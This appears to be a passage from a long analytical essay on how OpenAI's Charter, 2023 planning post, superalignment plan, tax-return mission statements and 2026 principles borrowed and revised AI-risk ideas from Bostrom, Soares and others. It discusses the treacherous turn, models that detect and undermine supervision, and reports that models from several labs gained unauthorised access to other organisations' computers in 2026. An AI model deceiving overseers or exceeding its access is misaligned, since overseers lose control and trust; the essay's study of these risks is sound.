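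The Charter has not changed. Willison found that its text matched a copy stored in March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, including the assist clause. Since October 2025 the company has had a legal reason to keep it there. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which allowed OpenAI to restructure, the company commits that its new for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC) will publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

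Not for Private Gain counted the promise's survival as a success. Its comparison of the old structure, OpenAI's earlier proposal and the final agreement shows that the final agreement keeps the promise, while the earlier proposal would by default have dropped it. The agreement is less firm than this comparison suggests. OpenAI has to publish the principles and has said it will use them, but the agreement contains no procedure for applying them. It gives the nonprofit a veto over changes to the mission and several other matters, but not over changes to the Charter. Farrow and Marantz quote people familiar with OpenAI's governing documents who consider the Charter diluted "to the point of meaninglessness".

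### Whether the time had come by 2026

Farrow and Marantz argue that OpenAI may already have reached the point described in the clause. Altman wrote about superintelligence on his blog in June 2025: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." They suggest that, under the Charter, this could have been the time for OpenAI to stop competing and cooperate with its rivals.

This reading overlooks a condition in the clause. The promise applies when a particular rival is close to AGI and OpenAI is not already ahead of it, so AGI being near in general is not enough. Altman did not name any such rival. If OpenAI was about to build AGI first, he could have believed everything in his post, and the promise still would not have required OpenAI to help anyone.

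The argument was stronger by September 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its leaders openly talked about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It is hard to maintain that AGI is arriving but that its development has not yet reached a late stage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote in the essay "An Alien Mind" that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The assist clause begins with nearly the same worry.

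The remaining conditions leave OpenAI plenty of room to refuse. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for a safety-conscious rival, and its chief executive had pressed for the clause. But Pachocki's judgment covered every laboratory, including Anthropic. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's and Meta's, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. OpenAI could cite such an incident to argue that a rival was not careful enough, although OpenAI's own record that summer was arguably worse.

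Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission, due that autumn, whether it still stood by the promise and how it had prepared to keep it. The answer may depend on whether OpenAI's directors treat helping a rival as one of the "safety and security issues" on which they may consider only the mission. If it is such an issue, they cannot refuse because of the cost to investors. If it is an ordinary business decision, they have to weigh that cost, which could be nearly everything the company is worth. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

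## How "Planning for AGI and beyond" was drafted and what it took

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond" on 24 February 2023 under Altman's name, three months after it released ChatGPT. The post describes what the company wants from AGI, how it plans to release its systems and what could go wrong. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, had commented on a draft, arguing with it point by point, and soon after publication he posted his comments online beside the draft and final sentences. The comparison shows some of what Altman changed and, in places, a possible reason.

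### The draft and its readers

For each passage, Soares gives the draft, the comment he sent Altman and the published text. After publication he added blunter remarks, because he feared his polite comments had made large disagreements look minor. Those remarks are good evidence of what he thought, but they can't have affected OpenAI's post.

The comparison is incomplete because Soares withheld five pieces of the draft at Altman's request. Altman had cut three of them: a statement next to the sentence about the assist clause, another next to a sentence on scrutiny of AGI projects, and a third that referred back to OpenAI's plan for alignment research. The other two were early versions of sentences that Altman published. Soares also reproduced only the passages he had commented on, so outsiders can't tell whether the rest of the post was in the draft he saw.

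Altman thanks "the OpenAI team" and ten people by name, including Soares. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Jack Clark had left to help found Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board. Allan Dafoe, who had written about superintelligence policy with Bostrom, was by then at DeepMind. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board. Kevin Scott and Brad Smith were senior executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Brian Chesky ran Airbnb. Of the ten, Bostrom thanks only Christiano in *Superintelligence*.

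Soares approved of much of the draft, writing "hooray" beside one passage about risk and "+1" beside many others. But after publication he wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "on track to get everyone killed", and that its actions would matter more than its words. Anybody who saw only his name in the acknowledgments could easily have taken him for a supporter.

### The return of Bostrom's vocabulary

The Charter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "existential" or "takeoff", but Altman used all three in 2023. The draft Soares received already contained "existential", "takeoff" and "superintelligent", so he did not introduce them. Another reader might have suggested them earlier, since the order in which Altman consulted people isn't known.

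Altman wrote that some people in AI thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". The term "existential risk" goes back to Bostrom's (2002) paper *Existential Risks*, but by 2023 it was in common use among politicians and newspapers. Altman's sentence describes how OpenAI would behave and doesn't commit him to any view of how likely a catastrophe is.

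"Takeoff" is also a shared term in AI risk writing. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued at length about fast takeoff in what became known as the Foom Debate, which *Superintelligence 6* recommended to readers of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. In 2018 Christiano redefined "slow takeoff" to mean that the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Altman writes that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe" but doesn't say whose definition he means.

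Altman's reasons for preferring a gradual transition are more revealing than the word. He writes that it would give people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Bostrom had written that a slow takeoff would offer "excellent opportunities for human political processes to adapt and respond", since governments could negotiate treaties and universities could train new kinds of expert. Altman had recommended Bostrom's book, so he probably borrowed the argument, although anyone who thought about the question for long might reach the same conclusion.

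The draft warns about "a misaligned superintelligent AGI". "Superintelligent" comes from Bostrom, "AGI" from Goertzel and Legg, and "misaligned" from the vocabulary of alignment that MIRI had helped to spread. OpenAI had an alignment team by then, so Altman did not need an outside source for the phrase. Elsewhere in the draft, he had defined aligned models as ones that "reliably follow their users' intentions", but he removed that definition. Under it, a system that faithfully helped a tyrant would count as aligned. Yet right after the warning about misaligned AGI, Altman warned of such a tyrant, "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead".

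That last phrase is the best verbal evidence of Bostrom's influence in the post. Altman probably borrowed it from Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", since he kept the rare adjective and the idea of a lead that settles everything. But he narrowed the idea. In Bostrom's account, any project or AI might gain such an advantage, including a well-meaning American company. Altman mentions only autocratic regimes, at a time when many people thought OpenAI itself was ahead. Sutskever and Brockman had been less selective in 2017, when they told Musk that he might become the dictator.

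Altman also took a worry from AI risk writing to answer it. He writes of "one shot to get it right" scenarios, and his quotation marks suggest that he was reporting somebody else's view. In his preface, Bostrom says it looks as if "we will only get one chance". Reviews repeated the point, including Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that people must solve alignment on the "first critical try". Altman could have had any of these in mind, so he fairly clearly drew on AI risk writing in general, but it is unclear whether he drew on any one author.

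### The most important project in human history

Near the end of the post, OpenAI calls the transition to a world with superintelligence "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". In his preface, Bostrom similarly calls the challenge of superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". Both hedge, use "most important", add an adjective for fear, and rank the task against all of human history.

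Altman could have known Bostrom's sentence without remembering the preface, because the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted it when announcing the book. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, Bostrom calls the eventual success of AI research "arguably the most important event in all of human history", which is closer to Altman's ending. Two months before the book came out, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in a newspaper that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history". Ranking AI this high was therefore common among people who worried about it. The combination of importance and fear still makes Bostrom's preface the most likely model, and Altman's sentence is probably a borrowing, though only barely.

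Altman changed Bostrom's "challenge" to "project", which suits a company that was carrying it out, and added "hopeful". He left out Bostrom's next point, that whether humanity succeeds or fails, this is probably the last challenge it will ever face. Soares withheld the draft of Altman's sentence but noted that its phrasing was similar, so the comparison to the rest of history did not come from Soares.

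### What changed after Soares commented

Several of Altman's revisions fit comments that Soares had made:

| Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Published post |
|---|---|---|
| AGI could help in discovering "new scientific knowledge" | This is an understatement | Adds "that changes the limits of possibility" |
| AGI should be "an amplifier of human will" | A good future takes more than giving everyone more power | AGI should be "an amplifier of humanity" |
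| Releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a one-shot scenario | It doesn't help with the one-shot problems he expects | It would "minimize" such scenarios |
| Releases let OpenAI "learn as much as we can" | Interpretability research is another way to learn | Omits the phrase |
| OpenAI might "significantly change our plans" | Too vague | Adds "around continuous deployment" |
| Safety and capabilities often advance together | Capabilities run far ahead of alignment | Adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase |

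The addition about the ratio is the most likely to have come from Soares. He had warned that if developers kept the current "capabilities/alignment ratio", or even a slightly better one, "we die". Altman also used the word "ratio" for this comparison, though he inverted the ratio, and he opened the new sentence with "That said", as people do when they concede a point. Altman certainly had Soares's comments, so this meets the test for a probable borrowing.

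Altman adopted the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress as a measure, but without the urgency. If safety research advances at a tenth of the speed of capabilities one year and a fifth the next, the ratio rises, as Altman wanted, but safety still falls further behind. Soares thought a slightly better ratio would not save anybody. Altman didn't say how much better it had to be, or how OpenAI would measure it.

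Soares objected to "amplifier of human will". He compared giving everybody more power to spoiling a child, and suggested "an amplifier of all the best parts of humanity" instead. Altman dropped "will" but did not adopt the suggestion, and Soares dismissed the new phrase as an "applause light", slang among AI risk writers for words that invite approval but mean little. The original phrase resembled wording about individual human wills that Musk had drafted for OpenAI's founding announcement.

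The idea returned in June 2026, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan for what TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* describes as a "third phase" of the company. They wrote that AI should "help people pursue their goals, not become untethered from them". Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the passage, thought it felt "a little new". Its meaning is close to that of the phrase Altman had removed three years earlier, though the second half also addresses a fear of AI systems with purposes of their own.

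A change that followed one of Soares's comments wasn't necessarily caused by it. Nine other named people had read a draft, their comments are private, and some of them would have raised the same points. Christiano or Toner might well have worried that capabilities were ahead of safety, and anybody might have called a sentence vague. Altman also revised for reasons unrelated to Soares. He cut a sentence calling AGI "a tremendous shared triumph", although Soares had endorsed the passage. He added "societal disruption" to a list of risks that Soares had approved as it stood, and changed "we" in the same sentence to "society and the developers of AGI".

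Some revisions that fit Soares's comments still didn't give him what he wanted. By adding "around continuous deployment", Altman made his promise clearer but narrower, since OpenAI could now keep it by delaying a release while it trained the next model. Soares thought Altman had rephrased some sentences so that people with different expectations could accept them, but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the main disagreements.

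A paragraph that Soares did not reproduce also likely shows outside influence. In it, Altman says that companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for training. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed that this referred to ARC Evals, a new project that tested whether AI models were dangerous. He also noted that Karnofsky had published advice for AI companies earlier that week. He called part of his reconstruction "total guesswork", but the acknowledgments support it, since both Karnofsky and Christiano, who had founded ARC, had read the post. OpenAI had also let ARC test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The paragraph's last sentence, which asks that major governments have insight into large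 training runs, can be explained without these influences, because Altman had proposed something similar in 2015.

### Access for everyone

One principle stayed the same despite strong criticism. Altman wanted people to share the benefits of AGI, access to it and control over it "widely and fairly". Soares agreed about the benefits but objected to sharing access, because he thought an early AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world. He compared equal access with "a nuclear bomb in every household", nearly the same image Alexander had used against OpenAI in 2015. Soares accepted that access should be widespread once the most dangerous period was over. He also opposed letting a committee govern AGI while the world was still in danger.

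Altman seems to have been defending the founders' original preference for many AIs over one, but his account of what that preference had meant is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later account. In a footnote he writes that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", and that OpenAI had moved from believing it should release everything to asking how to safely share access and benefits. But the founders had privately accepted some secrecy by January 2016, and a year after the footnote OpenAI published Sutskever's email from that month to show that the mission had never required it to give AGI away.

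### Trial and error

The largest disagreement was about how to prepare for AGI. Altman wanted OpenAI to "continuously learn and adapt by deploying less powerful versions of the technology", with "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Bostrom had concluded in *Existential Risks* that people could not rely on trial and error to deal with existential risks. People learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and wars by living through many of them and correcting their mistakes, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to do better next time.

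OpenAI adopted Bostrom's word for the danger, but also a method he had ruled out for such dangers. The two are compatible only if mistakes with weaker systems do little harm and teach lessons that still hold for much stronger ones.

On the first point, Altman was closer to Bostrom than he might seem. Bostrom says that in a slow takeoff "different approaches can be tried and tested in sequence", and that most preparations made beforehand would become obsolete as better solutions appeared. Altman likewise says that the best decisions will depend on the path the technology takes, which "makes planning in a vacuum very difficult". But Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. In a fast one, he writes, "humanity's fate essentially depends on preparations previously put in place", and people may not notice anything unusual until it is too late.

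They disagreed more deeply on the second point. Bostrom's book includes a story in which companies put increasingly capable AI into cars, household robots and weapons. Some accidents happen, engineers fix the causes, and everyone concludes that smarter systems are safer. That holds until a system is smart enough to behave well because it is still weak, and then to stop once it no longer needs to. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. If he is right, a long record of successful releases could make people more confident without making them safer.

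In his comments, Soares similarly did not think releasing products would smooth out the sudden changes he expected, because he thought those changes had little to do with how companies released anything. He wrote that the policy didn't help with one-shot problems, and he suspected it was a "rationalization" for the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. He may be right about the motive, but the argument for the policy could still be sound.

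Alexander accepted the argument for gradual change but complained that OpenAI wasn't following it. He thought a company that wants to let society adapt should release one system, wait until people have adapted and alignment researchers have learned what they can, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to release GPT-4. Alexander thought nobody had even partly adapted to ChatGPT. He compared OpenAI's post to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change starts to be a real threat, while continuing to sell oil.

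### Going faster now to go slower later

In a footnote, Altman gives part of a better case for OpenAI's policy than the one in the post's main text. He distinguishes when AGI arrives from how fast it then improves, which gives four combinations. He reports that many people at OpenAI thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", partly because an early AGI would leave "less of a compute overhang".

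"Overhang" is another distinctive term. Bostrom uses "hardware overhang" for the glut of computing power that Yudkowsky and colleagues had described in 2010. In his example, a program that runs on a personal computer could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars, whereas scaling up one that needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive. If developers build AGI as soon as the largest computers can run it, nobody can quickly scale it up. If they wait ten years, it may run on cheap machines. Bostrom mentions expensive supercomputers as one reason why a slow takeoff remains possible. OpenAI's argument for hurrying probably came from his chapter, directly or through later discussions of it, though he did not conclude that people should hurry.

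The same chapter describes a second kind of overhang, though the case for it had already weakened by 2023. Bostrom imagined an AI that reached roughly human level, then read the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks and became superintelligent. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked why such an AI wouldn't have read most of the internet on the way to human level. OpenAI's language models had done more or less that. In another footnote, Altman lists similar "gifts", developments that had turned out better than people feared. AGI would apparently need so much computing power that the world would know who was building it. Agents that evolved by competing with one another in ways nobody could observe looked less likely. Language models could also learn from what people had written and preferred.

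Alexander reconstructed three arguments that he thought OpenAI might be relying on. In the first, careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones in the race. They can use up that lead now, while researchers study chatbots that say rude things, or save it until they have dangerous systems to study, when two extra years would help much more. The second is the argument about computing power. The third is that an early, frightening accident that killed only a few people would persuade governments and companies to act while they still had years to spare.

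All three depend on trading time now for time later. Suppose that each year lost now buys *r* years in the critical period, and that a year in that period is worth *v* times as much as a year now. The trade is worth making if

$$rv>1$$

In an online discussion around the time of Altman's post, Christiano said that developers would break even if they lost one year early on and gained half a year later, when time was twice as valuable. He thought most safety work at the time was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, although the average difference was smaller. If the difference were tenfold, developers would come out ahead by gaining back just over a tenth of the lost time. But Christiano, who had read Altman's draft, thought the trade was no longer a good one. He thought AI progress had probably stopped being beneficial on balance around the time of GPT-3, in 2020.

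Alexander's figures suggest that the condition is demanding. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, so alignment researchers seemed to have eight years left instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted. But if AI companies really had used up twelve years, and each year in the final period was worth two earlier ones, going faster would have had to lengthen that period by six years to make up for the loss.

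He doubted that anyone would get the time back. DeepMind had thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought it had a lead, but within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. Alignment researchers told him that existing systems already gave them more than enough to study. The plan also required every company that was hurrying now to slow down later, just when its products were worth the most.

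The argument about computing power faced another difficulty in 2024, when newspapers reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand AI chip production. More chips would let a new AGI multiply faster, which he had said he wanted to avoid. He could answer that chips in constant use for AI are not an overhang, but developers could still reassign them to a new system.

### Safety work on the strongest models

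Altman's other departure was to call it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately. "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models," he wrote. His main example of progress is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using people's ratings of its answers. This safety technique also made the product much more useful. OpenAI had reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

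The history of that technique supports both sides. By 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and their colleagues had used Atari games and simulated robots to work out how to train AI from human preferences. They didn't need a powerful model for this, but nobody could have learned how well the technique worked on language without one.

Soares agreed that work on capabilities and work on alignment were often connected, but he didn't think this justified building stronger systems yet. He thought that if capabilities stopped advancing that day, researchers would still have many years of alignment work on existing systems, especially in understanding how they worked inside. He also doubted that techniques like InstructGPT's addressed the problems most likely to kill people.

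Soares had a similar objection to OpenAI's plan to use AI to help align AI. He and Yudkowsky had already disagreed with the plan in a post that Rob Bensinger, their colleague at MIRI, wrote on their behalf, although they praised OpenAI for publishing one and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. When Altman referred back to the plan in a sentence of his draft, Soares commented that it basically wouldn't work "unless the early systems are already very aligned". Altman deleted the sentence but kept an earlier passage describing the plan, in which AI would first help people check the output of more complex models and later suggest better ways of aligning them.

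Later events have supported both sides of the dispute. Hundreds of millions of people used several generations of AI before anyone at OpenAI spoke of AGI arriving, which is closer to the gradual transition Altman hoped for in 2023 than to a takeoff lasting days. But the transition could still speed up, and Altman himself had written that even a slow one would probably "happen pretty quickly in the final stages". In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that if AI starts to speed up research dramatically, people will by default have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error", which would leave OpenAI unable to use its method when the stakes were highest.

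In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. In one respect, Altman's policy was supposed to produce incidents like these, since they exposed a dangerous failure before it became a catastrophe. They also came close to the early warning in Alexander's third argument. But Pachocki's essay that September shows he did not think safety had kept up after three and a half years of increasingly strong releases.

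## How the borrowed wording was revised and removed

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission on its tax return every year, and the US tax authorities can use the description to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. The returns therefore record when the official wording changed. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the text for each year from 2016 to 2024. There are six versions:

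| Returns for | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | The goal is to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", to spread the benefits widely and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". |
| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the sentence about belonging to a larger community and sharing plans openly |
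| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | The mission is to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that "benefits humanity". OpenAI itself will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". |
| 2022 and 2023 | The AI now "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | The mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with nothing else |

The first version took little from AI risk writing, but that writing probably influenced the first deletion. OpenAI stopped promising to share its plans openly in its return for 2018, the same year its Charter said it expected to publish less. Sutskever had accepted Scott Alexander's argument for publishing less, which drew on Bostrom.

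"Safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrongly reports that it had been in every earlier return. Every return from 2016 to 2023 did mention "safe AI technology", but the mission in the 2024 return doesn't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, described the change in an article carried by Claims Journal (2026). Gioino quotes his conclusion that OpenAI was making profits "a higher priority than the safety of its products".

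The deletion of "safely" is weaker evidence for that than it looks. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its mission statement with an older sentence from its 2018 Charter, which it had already used in December 2024 when arguing for a restructuring (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still mentions AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work, as the reason for setting up a Safety and Security Committee, so the word was not removed throughout the filing.

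The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is harder to explain innocently. OpenAI still had the phrase in its return for 2023, which it signed in November 2024. By then, according to Gioino, investors had provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company restructured. The phrase had become difficult to defend, and OpenAI dropped it from the next return, which has Altman's name on it and is dated 17 November 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring took effect.

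Ebrahim also worried that nobody could hold the boards to a goal that their mission doesn't mention. The agreement with California's attorney general partly addresses this concern, because it requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. But the mission sentence doesn't mention safety. Even so, it is the closest of the six to Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be for the benefit of "all of humanity".

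### The strongest language, May to July 2023

Altman used the word "existential" once in his February 2023 planning post. OpenAI made its strongest statements about danger over the next five months.

On 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and wrote that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". Bostrom's 2002 paper had called "the reactive approach" to such risks unworkable. The match is close, but nothing shows that the three had read the paper, and other writers had repeated the point for twenty years. The idea came from AI risk writing, though not necessarily from Bostrom directly.

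They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capabilities could grow each year. They also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Bostrom had discussed an international project in *Superintelligence*, and Altman had proposed government monitoring in 2015. Two of the six people they thanked also had personal ties to Bostrom's circle. Miles Brundage had reviewed the book, and Jade Leung had helped found a centre for AI governance at Bostrom's institute.

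The three made an exception for weaker models, which they thought companies should be free to develop without licences or audits. They considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies. They could therefore talk about existential risk without asking for new restrictions on what OpenAI was selling.

A week later Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman was publicly endorsing the claim, but in someone else's wording. The statement is narrower than Bostrom's concept of existential risk, which also covers a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses control.

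In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and might arrive within the decade. They admitted that nobody had a way to control such a system or stop it "going rogue". Existing methods relied on people judging an AI's behaviour, and people would not be able to judge an AI much smarter than themselves.

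They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on enormous amounts of computing power so that it could align stronger systems. They would use AI to help people judge answers too difficult to check alone. They would search the resulting model for bad behaviour, in what it did and in its internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. They hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years.

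In a footnote, OpenAI listed its models' "inability to successfully detect and undermine supervision during training" among the assumptions that might fail, which shows how well it knew the older arguments. A model that could detect and undermine supervision might make what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, behaving well only for as long as it had to. Altman's 2015 essays, the Charter and the planning post don't mention this possibility.

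OpenAI promised the new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz of the *New Yorker* that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, according to passages reproduced by Mowshowitz. Leike called the effort "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

### The Gentle Singularity

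By 2025 Altman was describing much the same future in a different tone. In "Three Observations", a blog post from February, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and, in one sense, "just another tool". He now used the term to mean a system that could work on increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is a lower standard than the Charter's, which requires AGI to outperform people.

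Altman (2025) published "The Gentle Singularity" in June. Bostrom had avoided the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations, but Altman seems to have wanted them. Altman also wrote that "the merge happens slowly", returning to the union of humans and machines he had discussed in 2015. These ideas come from Vinge and Kurzweil.

He still wrote about "takeoff", in his opening announcement that it had started. In 2015 he had feared that progress might suddenly "go vertical" and get out of control. Now he wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is "one smooth curve". He is right about exponential curves. If a capability *I* grows at a constant rate *k*, then over any period of length *s* it multiplies by the same factor, whatever the starting date *t*₀:

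$$\frac{I(t_0+s)}{I(t_0)}=e^{ks}$$

No date on an exponential curve can be the start of a takeoff, because the proportional growth rate is the same before and after it. Bostrom's takeoff starts when AI reaches roughly human level, and during it people may lose their chance to influence what happens next. Altman used "takeoff" for a period he expected to feel "impressive but manageable".

He treated self-improvement similarly. In 2015 he had given recursive self-improvement as a reason nobody could be confident that dangerous AI was far off. In 2025 he described researchers using AI to speed up AI research as "a larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and moved on to the benefits of fitting a decade of research into a year.

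Farrow and Marantz write that Altman's use of "alignment" turned a deadly threat into an inconvenience, because his example of misaligned AI was the social media feed that keeps people scrolling. The example is mild, and it describes software that does what its owners want at the expense of its users, whereas AI risk writers mostly worry about systems that nobody can control. But the example had already appeared in AI risk writing. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used recommendation algorithms as an early warning of what more intelligent systems might do, a warning that Altman left out.

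Farrow and Marantz are less fair to the definition that comes before the example. Altman wanted a robust guarantee that AI would act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". This is much more demanding than following users' intentions, the definition he had cut from his planning post in 2023. It resembles Yudkowsky's idea of what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Altman also thought people should solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Most AI risk writers would agree with that order.

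### What "Our principles" keeps and leaves out

On 26 April 2026 Altman published "Our principles", which lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He repeats the Charter's mission word for word. He also promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", which resembles OpenAI's 2018 promise not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". He says in half a sentence that OpenAI must continue its work on "technical alignment".

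In some ways Altman goes further than the Charter on power. He wants democratic processes, rather than the laboratories alone, to settle the most important questions about AI. But he presents the future as a choice between a handful of companies "using and controlling superintelligence" and ordinary people holding power in a decentralized way. Both options assume that somebody controls the superintelligence, an assumption Alexander had complained about in 2015. In his planning post, Altman had warned of both a misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic regime, but only the second danger has a clear counterpart in the principles.

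The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out another missing possibility, a world with many competing AI providers. Altman focuses on giving people access to AI, so OpenAI could remain one of a few central suppliers and still claim to be decentralizing power.

He names two specific risks, attacks on software and someone using AI to create a new pathogen. Both involve people misusing a system that works. He comes closest to the older fear when he writes that AI's "emergent behaviors will become increasingly difficult to predict", but he says OpenAI will "embrace that uncertainty" by advancing carefully and learning from releases. He doesn't mention extinction, existential risk, takeoff, a race between developers, the assist clause or OpenAI's fiduciary duty to humanity.

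Altman promises to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't explain these omissions, perhaps because he saw the principles as an addition to the Charter, which remains in force.

Altman explains one change of mind, about the language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news, and it released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. OpenAI's announcement of the decision quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less for reasons of safety and security, so GPT-2 was the first prominent case in which OpenAI acted on that sentence. Altman now says the fear was "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing AI gradually.

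Altman is probably right that GPT-2 was harmless, but this doesn't show that the delay was a mistake, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. He accepts this reasoning elsewhere in the principles, where he promises to err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". The episode also has little bearing on Bostrom's argument, because nobody thought GPT-2 might take over the world.

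### Counting the words

The table below shows how often some of the main terms appear per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets. It covers the 2015 essays (about 2,430 words, as reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*), the Charter (430), the main text of the 2023 planning post (1,580) and the 2026 principles (1,100). The counts exclude titles and related forms such as "misaligned", "racing" and "superintelligent".

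| Term | 2015 essays | 2018 Charter | 2023 post | 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | 27.9 (12) | 13.3 (21) | 1.8 (2) |
| Superintelligence or SMI | 9.9 (24) | 0 | 1.3 (2) | 0.9 (1) |
| Existential or extinction | 0 | 0 | 0.6 (1) | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 | 1.9 (3) | 1.8 (2) |
| Takeoff | 0 | 0 | 0.6 (1) | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 2.3 (1) | 0.6 (1) | 0 |

The clearest change is the decline of "AGI". OpenAI used the term twelve times in the short Charter, while Altman used it only twice in the much longer principles. In 2026 he mostly wrote "AI", and once "truly general AI". But "AGI" came from Goertzel and Legg, so its decline is weak evidence about Bostrom's influence. "Alignment" was about as frequent in 2026 as in 2023.

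Most of the other numbers are too small to show a trend. "Race" has its highest rate in the Charter because OpenAI used it once in a very short text. The count for the 2023 post leaves out its notes and a passage in favour of short timelines and a slow takeoff. That passage uses "takeoff" four more times, and including it would raise the word's rate from 0.6 to about 3.

A count also misses ideas expressed in other words. Altman begins the 2015 essays, the most frightening of the four texts, by calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's "continued existence". They still rank as the calmest by this measure because they never use "existential" or "extinction". A count can also include a word whose meaning has changed. Altman kept "takeoff" in 2025 but removed most of the danger from it. The documents also differ in purpose, and a company setting out principles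 for its products will naturally write more about users than a founder arguing for regulation.

Word counts also don't measure how much alignment work OpenAI does. After the *New Yorker* article appeared, an OpenAI researcher who writes under the name "roon" replied that the alignment team was one of the company's largest research programmes and had plenty of computing power. He thought its work was as relevant to existential safety as the original superalignment team's had been. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI does useful alignment work, but doubts that either team had a workable plan for aligning a superintelligence.

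### The return of the vocabulary in 2026

A few weeks before Altman published the principles, OpenAI issued *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals that mentions "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems". Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the admission but read the phrase as partly a euphemism for a superintelligence killing everyone.

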